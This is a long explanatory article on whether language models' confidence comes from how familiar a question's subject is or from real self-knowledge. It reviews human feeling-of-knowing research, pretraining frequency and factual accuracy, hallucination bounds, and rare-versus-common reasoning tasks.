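# Pretraining frequency and familiarity as a cue for language model confidence

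## What it means for confidence to rest on familiarity

A language model may be confident in an answer because it has learned the fact in question, or because the question mentions something that was common in its training text. The two usually go together, but a question such as "In what year did Isaac Newton's maternal grandmother die?" is an exception. Newton's name appears often in training text, while the year his grandmother died hardly appears at all. A model can therefore recognise the name but have no information about the year. If it still gives a year confidently, its confidence may come from the familiarity of Newton's name.

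Recognition of this kind is a familiarity cue when it serves as evidence that one can answer. The idea comes from research on human memory. Whether it describes language models matters because people often use a model's apparent confidence to decide whether to check its answers.

### Exposure and the kinds of confidence

Models learn most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretraining frequency, or exposure, of a person, fact or type of problem is the number of times it occurs in that text. For the Newton question, the count for his name matters, but so does the co-occurrence of the grandmother and the year, which is how often the two appear in the same document or within a set number of words of each other. The text could mention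 Newton a million times without ever giving the year.

"Confidence" can refer to several measurable quantities. Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number. Output consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times with some randomness in the sampling. If sixteen of twenty answers give the same year, consistency is 80%, whether or not the year is right. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to predict a property such as whether the answer will be correct. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups existing methods in much the same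 way. These measures can give different results for the same answer. For example, a probe may detect information in the network that the model's words don't reflect.

Timing matters too. Prospective confidence is a model's estimate, made before it answers, that it will answer correctly. Fu and colleagues obtain it by asking the model whether it can answer the question and comparing the probabilities of the two replies:

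J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A J near 1 means that the model judges it can answer. An illusion is when the model judges that it can answer but gets the answer wrong, as it would if it confidently gave a wrong year for Newton's grandmother. An omission is when it judges that it cannot answer but would have been right.

A model that judges its confidence after answering can use the answer itself, for instance by checking whether it fits the rest of what the model has written. Before answering, the model has only the text of the question, so a familiar name can sway the judgement more. However, the network may already have computed a candidate answer while processing the question, and the judgement could draw on that. A model asked for its confidence after answering may also simply endorse what it has just written. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know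 What They Know*, avoid this by asking the factual question and the "do you know this?" question in separate conversations.

### Calibration and discrimination

The ten answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right |
| 2 | 95% | right |
| 3 | 90% | wrong |
| 4 | 85% | right |
| 5 | 80% | right |
| 6 | 75% | wrong |
| 7 | 70% | right |
| 8 | 60% | wrong |
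| 9 | 52% | right |
| 10 | 45% | wrong |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. In the table, the average confidence is 75% and six of the ten answers are right, so the model shows overconfidence, or confidence above accuracy, of 15 percentage points. Overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others in an average, so researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. The five most confident answers average 89.6% confidence and four are right, a gap of 9.6 points. The other five average 60.4% and two are right, a gap of 20.4 points. The expected calibration error is the average size of the bin gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is also 15 points, because the model is overconfident in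 both bins.

Discrimination is a separate property, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the wrong answers have confidence of 90%, 75%, 60% and 45%, and two right answers rank above the first, four above the second, five above the third and all six above the fourth, then the right answer ranks higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.71.

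Neither measure can replace the other. Subtracting 15 points from every confidence in the table would eliminate the average gap but leave the AUROC at 0.71, because the answers would keep the same order. Assigning 60% to every answer would also eliminate the gap, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 because ties count as half.

Park and colleagues found a case of this in Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from 2025. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 93% correctly and claimed to know the answer to 96%. Its claims were accurate for 91% of questions, slightly fewer than if it had claimed to know every answer, so the high figure doesn't show good self-knowledge. The published figures imply that Gemini claimed to know the answers to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

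A model can get a good AUROC from familiarity alone. Suppose half the questions in a test are about famous people and half are about obscure ones, and a model gets 80% of the famous half right and 20% of the obscure half. If its confidence is always 80% for famous people and 20% for obscure ones, it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over the whole test is 0.80. But its AUROC within either half is 0.5, because it gives every question in that half the same confidence and so can't tell, for example, which questions about Newton it will get wrong.

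### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that an answer is in memory before they have recalled it. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) distinguish two uses of the term in *Knowing we know before we know*. Hart, who began this research in the 1960s, asked people about answers they had just failed to recall. Lynne Reder used the term for a fast judgement that comes before any search of memory and helps a person decide whether to search.

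The experiment behind the familiarity hypothesis tested how people quickly judge whether they know an answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people unfamiliar two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some often enough for people to learn the answers. For each problem, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, a deadline meant to make them choose before they could find the answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) report in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* that people then had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they chose retrieval and 20 seconds if they chose calculation. Correct, on-time retrieval paid far better, so people had a reason to choose it when they felt they knew the answer.

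Reder and Ritter's second experiment used 18 problems over 200 training trials. Half the problems were multiplication and half used an invented operation called "sharp". Among the trials, Reder and Ritter included problems with the operator switched, so someone who had practised 23 × 27 might now see 23 sharp 27, a problem they had never solved. People chose to retrieve the answer from memory just as often for the switched problems as for the ones they had practised. Their choice was predicted by how often they had seen the two numbers together.

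Although the feeling of knowing failed on problems designed to make it fail, the same people were good at the task as a whole. They were usually right about whether they could retrieve an answer or had to calculate it.

The feeling might still have come from an answer if people mistook the switched problem for the old one and caught an early glimpse of the old answer. Schunn and colleagues tested this with problems that people saw repeatedly but seldom answered. On an average of five out of every seven showings, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen, so the problem became familiar but its answer did not. People still chose retrieval more often the more they had seen these problems, and the seldom-answered problems did not differ from ordinary ones once the analysis accounted for total viewing time. This is direct evidence against the early-glimpse explanation, though it comes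 from only 20 people.

The same paper turns the idea into a computational model in which numbers, operators and whole problems are nodes in a network. The resting strength of a node is

B = c Σ tᵢ^(−d)

where tᵢ is the time since the i-th exposure and c and d are constants. Every exposure adds something, and what it adds fades. When a problem appears, each of its parts sends activation to all the problems that contain it, and the activation of the strongest problem node, A, sets the probability of choosing retrieval:

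P = N[(A − T) / σ]

N is the cumulative normal curve, T is the person's own threshold, and σ is a fixed spread. No term in the formula represents the answer. Each operator belonged to nine problems, so its activation was divided among all of them, which is why switching it made so little difference. The model accounted for 85% of the variance in people's choices in the 1992 data. Much of that came from the individual thresholds, since a version that scrambled the order of the trials still accounted for 54%.

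The Newton question has a similar structure. "Newton" corresponds to the two familiar numbers, and "the year the maternal grandmother died" corresponds to the operator. Asking about any other relative or fact would leave the familiar part unchanged.

Other researchers found the same effect with words, in judgments people made after recall had failed. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words. Seeing the cue word beforehand raised people's feeling of knowing without improving their recall. Generating the target word, instead of reading it, improved recall but didn't change the feeling of knowing. The result was less clear-cut with general-knowledge questions, where seeing either the question's terms or the answer in advance raised the feeling of knowing.

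### What comes to mind

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, proposed a different source for the feeling of knowing. In the accessibility account of *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993), people find out whether they know something by trying to retrieve it, and they judge by how much comes to mind and how easily. They cannot tell directly whether the fragments they retrieve are correct, so wrong ones should raise the feeling of knowing too. Koriat rejects Hart's view that memory contains a monitor which can detect a stored item without retrieving it, much as a computer's directory lists a file without opening it.

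Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, summarise one of Koriat's experiments, in which people studied a nonsense string of letters, recalled what they could, and estimated their chance of recognising the whole string later. The estimates rose with the number of letters people recalled, whether correct or incorrect. They still predicted later recognition reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.55, and the number of letters recalled predicted it about as well, at 0.58. The judgement works because most of what comes to mind is right. On deceptive questions, which bring more wrong information to mind than right, a stronger feeling of knowing goes with worse performance.

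Koriat and Levy-Sadot argue that both accounts hold, but at different moments. Familiarity acts early and determines whether a search begins, and what the search turns up then adds to the feeling of knowing. Their example is close to the Newton case. When a group of Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in, none answered correctly and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but their actual recognition rate was 8%. Another group, asked about the College of William and Mary, gave no answers and correctly felt that they did not know. The possible states were the same for both questions, but only Yale was familiar enough to start people guessing.

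To test whether familiarity acts as a gate, the researchers wrote sets of four questions, such as who composed, and who choreographed, *Swan Lake* and the little-known ballet *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name many composers and few choreographers, so the composer questions bring more candidates to mind. Forty students estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, where guessing gives 25%. The estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. Having many candidates clearly raised the estimates when the subject was familiar, but barely raised them when it was unfamiliar. In a follow-up, this pattern appeared when people judged after a delay but not when they judged immediately, as expected if familiarity acts first. The researchers had tried to match familiar and unfamiliar questions for difficulty, but the questions were so hard that students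 offered any answer to only 12% of them, which makes the matching less meaningful.

Fu and colleagues looked for something like accessibility in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. As the model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, they asked it at successive points whether it could solve the problem correctly. Its judgement, J, moved closer to 0 or 1 as the context included more of its own reasoning. So the judgement responds to the accumulated reasoning as well as to the question. But the test compared the early judgements with the model's final yes or no, not with whether its solution was right. It shows that the model grew more certain, but the model could still have been wrong.

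### Three hypotheses about language models

A model's confidence may reflect how familiar the model is with the question. If this *familiarity hypothesis* is right, the model should be about as confident about Newton's grandmother as about any of his other relatives, and anyone who knew how well known Newton is could predict that confidence without examining the model. Such a prediction uses question-side information, which is available from the question alone.

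The *self-assessment hypothesis* is that a model's confidence depends on its own knowledge state. If two models have had equal exposure to Newton but only one has learned the year, only that one should be confident. Confidence would then carry model-side information, which depends on what the particular model knows. Fragments of a retrieval attempt would be enough for this, without anything like Hart's directory, as long as they reflect the particular model's chance of answering the question correctly.

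A third view, the *valid-cue hypothesis*, holds that the first two are compatible. People and models tend to know more about what they have encountered often, so familiarity is good evidence of knowledge. Relying on it is a form of self-assessment that fails only in particular cases, mainly when the subject is famous but the fact is rare. The replication by Paynter and colleagues fits this view. As an arithmetic problem became more familiar, people chose to retrieve the answer from memory more often, and the answers they retrieved were also more often correct.

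All three hypotheses allow confidence to rise with pretraining frequency, so observing that rise doesn't show which one is right. A better test is whether a model's confidence predicts its errors more accurately than the question alone does.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-knowledge. Park and colleagues treat cue familiarity as a confound that must be ruled out before concluding that a model knows what it knows. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that their field has largely abandoned the idea that even people have direct access to what they know, and treats all such judgements as inferences from cues. By that standard, a model that relied on familiarity would be doing nothing unusual. The valid-cue hypothesis also makes an empirical claim, that familiarity fails only in special cases. Reder and Ritter created those cases deliberately in their experiments. For a language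 model, the number of such cases depends on what people ask, and many of their questions are about famous people.

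## How often a fact was seen and whether the model gets it right

A model's accuracy on the Newton question could depend on how often its training text mentions Newton or on how often that text gives the year. These two explanations are hard to separate because counting facts in trillions of words is much harder than counting names. Many studies therefore count names or use a stand-in for the count.

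### How researchers count exposure

The simplest way to count mentions of something is to search the text for a string of characters. Infini-gram, a search index for very large bodies of text, gives the number of times any phrase occurs. But this number can be too low or too high. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds passages about the city and the animal.

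In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these errors in English Wikipedia. They labelled each mention with the person, place or thing it refers to, using hyperlinks, software that matches names to database entries (entity linking) and software that works out what words like "he" and "the team" refer to. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether passages found with these labels, or by searching for names, were about the right entity. At least 97% of the passages found with the labels were, compared with 84% of those found by searching for the exact full name. The figure fell to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included known aliases, which are usually added to catch missed mentions.

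Researchers get closer to counting facts by counting co-occurrence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted "relevant documents", which mention both the question's entity and the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. A page about Dante's exile from Florence would count, even if it never gave his birthplace. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information and 40% contained none. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) instead counts sentences that contain both terms. This excludes many accidental pairings, but a sentence can still mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there, and the method misses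 facts spread over two sentences.

Copied text distorts all of these counts. A biography that appears on a thousand websites adds a thousand to the count, although the wording is the same each time. Training a model on the same text six times multiplies the model's exposure to that text by six without changing the count.

If the training text is secret, researchers estimate how often it mentions a subject from the subject's popularity, usually measured by Wikipedia page views. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with page length, links and other statistics. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) counts the Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject, to separate globally known subjects from those known mainly to speakers of one language. Counting language editions can badly underestimate how often the training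 text mentions a politician who appears every day in one country's newspapers.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared entities' page views with how often they appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. From 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and places, they kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. Page views and counts had an average rank correlation of 0.76 across both groups, but only 0.41 within the common group and 0.10 within the rare group. Leaving out the middle of the range makes the overall correlation higher than it would be in a random sample. Page views can separate common entities from rare ones, but they are of little use for ranking the rare ones. *Popular Knowledge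 Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.35 between page views and name counts in 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

Counting in a different corpus seems to work much better. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five corpora, and the rank correlations between the corpora's counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. For the kind of facts trivia questions ask about, an open corpus is therefore a reasonable substitute for a secret one.

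### Early evidence from question answering

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion), on questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents in the pretraining data, and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

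The number of documents that mentioned the question's entity also predicted accuracy, as did the number that mentioned the answer. But among questions where the entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. This suggests that a famous name helps mainly because it appears alongside more facts.

Rare questions are, if anything, easier than common ones for a reader who has the answer at hand, which suggests that models don't miss them simply because they are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models that received the right paragraph showed the same pattern.

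To test whether seeing more relevant documents makes a model more accurate, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and another on C4 with some documents removed. They grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had, sampled 100 from each group, and removed every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents. On questions that had had few, both models did poorly and the difference was small.

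This is good evidence that the documents matter, with two reservations. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, and the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Testing both models on other questions would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The deletions also removed much other text about the same people and places, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the fact from the effect of seeing more about its subject.

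Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would know the answer, so they used the page views of the question's subject instead of the answer's frequency. Existing tests asked mostly about famous subjects. To cover the long tail, the very many entities that each appear only a few times, the researchers built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They took facts of 16 kinds, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the database Wikidata and turned them into questions with fixed templates.

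Across the ten models tested, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and correctness ranged from about 0.1 for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters to about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. The steep curves in such papers make the relationship look stronger because they average over hundreds of questions at a time. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between individual questions.

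The effect of popularity also depended on the kind of fact. For questions about which country something was in, accuracy was high and didn't rise with popularity, probably because a name often indicates the country. A model can guess that a village with a Polish name is in Poland without having read about it. For questions about directors, where a name helps little, accuracy rose clearly with popularity.

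Larger models gained mainly on popular subjects, those with more than about 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%. Kandpal and colleagues considered size highly beneficial even for rare facts, but the two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Kandpal's data showed accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rising nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same small amount. If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people who could read the text.

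### The long tail in newer models

The main findings have held up where researchers can count directly how often a fact appeared in the training text. Gottesman and colleagues trained twelve small models, with up to one billion parameters, on the Wikipedia text they had labelled. For their largest model, they compared five predictors of accuracy on PopQA: the number of passages mentioning the subject, the answer, or both, and the page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of passages mentioning both was the best predictor, as it was for models that other groups had trained on broader text. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones.

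*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the open model OLMo recalled it, across languages and from early in pretraining. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how simply OLMo models represent relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. This simplicity correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

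For stronger models, the evidence points to a different bottleneck. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a model that fails a question lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. A fact counted as stored ("encoded") if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. It counted as recalled if the model could answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where the band Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that venue).

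GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the pages. The last two rows cover only facts the model had stored.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
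| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models now store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. The recall results support this, and reasoning helps most where recall is worst. But the storage rates for rare and popular facts are both so close to 100% that they can't differ by many percentage points. The model lacked 5.5% of the less-viewed facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, so rare facts were still eleven times as likely to be missing. The test also covers only facts that Wikipedia includes, which leaves out much of the long tail, such as a private person's birthday that may appear only in a local obituary.

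Larger models still store more facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of obscure facts stored to estimate the size of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. Its 1,400 questions cover facts that a model can't infer from other facts, and the number a model stores rises with the logarithm of its parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues found the same kind of slow, steady gain, which can look like no gain over a narrow range of sizes.

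### Facts seen exactly once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. Their argument begins with a method of estimating how much one hasn't yet seen.

Suppose a text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two obscure people have one each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about someone who appears exactly once, which here is two in ten, or 20%. Good–Turing estimation uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next statement will be about someone new. A person who appeared once could easily not have appeared at all, so a high rate suggests that many other people are still missing. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee that with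 100 million statements, the estimate is within 0.06 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability.

A base model, one that has had only pretraining, learns to imitate its training text. If 20% of birthday questions concern people it has never read about, and the text normally answers such questions, the model will answer too. It has no information about the date, so it will be right about once in 365 tries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the earlier result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

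err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of responses that are wrong, sr is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so a model with δ = 0 must get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong.

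The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can do almost this well:

err ≤ sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N

where E is now the largest number of wrong answers, again 364. This gives 20.1%, which a model can reach by remembering every birthday it has seen and guessing the rest. The bound is informative only with a lot of data. With 100,000 examples, the third term of the lower bound is 33 points, so the bound falls below zero.

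The term δ is the difference between the total probability a model gives to the answers it considers likely (here, those with a probability above 1/364) and those answers' total share of the training distribution. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration at every confidence level. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two totals differed, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit to the text. A model can avoid the errors implied by the bound by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text does, but this makes δ large. Later training can teach a model to do this, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models.

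The theorem also assumes that facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so a model can't infer one birthday from another. It further assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more mistakes when the training text contains errors or facts can be phrased in several ways. Patterns between facts would reduce mistakes. For example, a model can often place a company's founding in the right era, though *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that a model that knows only that the company was founded after 1500 still has about 500 years to choose from.

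The bound guarantees errors on facts the model never saw, not on facts it saw once. The singletons only help to estimate how many unseen facts there are. Kandpal and colleagues found that models do worse on facts seen 20 times than on facts seen 2,000 times. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, which has to come from limits on what models store and retrieve. The theorem does apply to Newton's grandmother, because it depends on how often that particular question appears with its answer, regardless of Newton's fame.

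Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the share of false statements rose less than the share of facts seen once. They also trained language models further on short biographies, and these models made fewer errors when fewer facts were seen only once.

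They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut false statements by up to 40%, though the reduction was significant in only six of the eight set-ups. This fits the theorem, which allows a model to make fewer errors when δ is larger. Copied text can therefore change how a model behaves as well as distort the count.

### Results that show no relation

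Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found no consistent pattern between accuracy on PopQA and popularity, measured by the page views of the subject and of the answer. They were studying why models fail to correct their mistakes, and wanted to know whether a model resists correction more on familiar subjects. They tested Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on a tenth of the PopQA questions. When it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, gave it hints without revealing that answer, for up to ten rounds. They describe the popularity analysis as a test of how often the answer's words occur in the training text, but the results they show use page views.

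Jiang and colleagues then measured familiarity by the model's own accuracy over 100 attempts at each question. Questions that the model got right more often at the start also had higher accuracy after the hints. The researchers conclude that this measure is more informative than answer frequency. That is true almost by construction, since the measure uses performance on a question to predict later performance on the same question. It also reflects everything else that makes a question easy, such as a name that gives the answer away. The study did not compare the two measures on the same questions, because this test used TriviaQA, multiplication and two sets of harder exam questions instead of PopQA.

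The null result could mean that exposure doesn't matter much or that page views are a poor measure of it. The comparison by Gottesman and colleagues favours the second explanation, because on PopQA itself, counting passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. PopQA also consists largely of obscure subjects, for which Mozafari and colleagues found almost no relation between page views and exposure. Even a perfect count might not predict a model's final accuracy, though, because a model that works out an answer after several rounds of hints isn't recalling it from pretraining.

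*MemoReason* (2026) reports a null result based on name counts from the training text rather than page views. It tested whether OLMo 3 answers questions about a document better when the document uses real names instead of invented ones, and whether the advantage is larger for names that are common in the training text. Across 100 documents, the correlation between name frequency and this advantage was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). The counts were averaged over all the names in a document, and the model was given the document when it answered. The result is evidence against a simple benefit from familiar names, but it provides little evidence about how well a model recalls a fact it has seen many times.

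Whether a model gets a fact right probably depends mostly on how often that particular fact occurred in its training data, and the fame of the subject is a rough guide to this frequency. Frequency still leaves a lot unexplained. During training, the largest model of Gottesman and colleagues learned 8% of the facts that had occurred between one and ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that had occurred more than a thousand times. A model whose confidence tracked exposure perfectly would be underconfident about the rare facts it had learned and overconfident about the common ones it had forgotten.

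## Common and rare versions of the same reasoning task

Anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out 23 × 18 about as reliably as 24 × 18, however often they have seen either number. If a language model does better with the more common number, it may be remembering some answers instead of calculating them, or its calculation may work better on familiar numbers.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

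In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) looked for such a difference in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in it, and how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other.

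They then wrote 5,000 multiplication problems, such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They wrote 5,000 additions in the same way. Before each problem, the model saw a few solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples. They ranked the first numbers by their frequency in the Pile and calculated a performance gap:

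Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

Each tenth contains about ten first numbers, or 500 problems. The researchers also calculated the gap using how often the two numbers appear together, and how often the first number appears with the answer. These are GPT-J's results with two solved examples.

| | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
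|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right for the most common first numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. The difference also appeared between neighbouring numbers, with GPT-J over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

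Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with any number, so claims that a model can reason should wait until someone has checked them against its training text. They don't claim that frequency causes the gap in performance, and part of the gap may come from difficulty instead, because small and round numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are both common in text and easier to multiply by than a number like 87. This would also help explain why the gap was so much smaller for addition, where the choice of number affects difficulty less. Comparing 24 with 23 removes the difference in size, but this is only one pair, and 24 has many small factors while 23 is prime.

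Converting units of time avoids some of this problem, because the multiplier stays the same. GPT-J converted years to months with 57% accuracy after 16 examples, with a gap of 59 points between common and rare numbers. Converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, gave 99.6% accuracy after eight examples and no gap. So the model could apply this simple rule to common and rare numbers alike.

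How a model splits numbers into tokens is another possible cause. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists both tokenization and frequency as factors that studies of arithmetic need to control for, citing Singh and Strouse's 2024 finding that a leading model's errors varied with how it split digits.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) removed mentions of numbers and arithmetic symbols from a training collection, then compared a model trained on the remaining text with one trained on an unfiltered collection of the same size. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted arithmetic problems significantly better, which shows that text about numbers matters. But because the experiment removed all numbers, it can't show whether a model would multiply by 23 as well as by 24 if it had seen both equally often.

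### Common and rare tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common and rare tasks of similar difficulty. Models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is and how probable the input and the correct output are as text, even when a problem has a single correct answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. Both models' training text is secret, so the researchers estimated frequencies from open collections such as C4.

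The main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. In C4, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13.

The researchers told the models which shift to use, showed them an example and asked them to decode 100 ordinary sentences. GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on each of the other 22. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because a shift of 2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 decoded well. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13 (rot-13), which is by far the most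 common in C4.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use. Reverse alphabetical order might be harder regardless of its rarity, so the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy on numbers was similar in both directions, at 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending.

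### Answers that sound right

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on decoding rot-13 while varying the probability of the output. They took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, then shuffled the words of that second set to make a third. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

Bayes' rule suggests why this happens:

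P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

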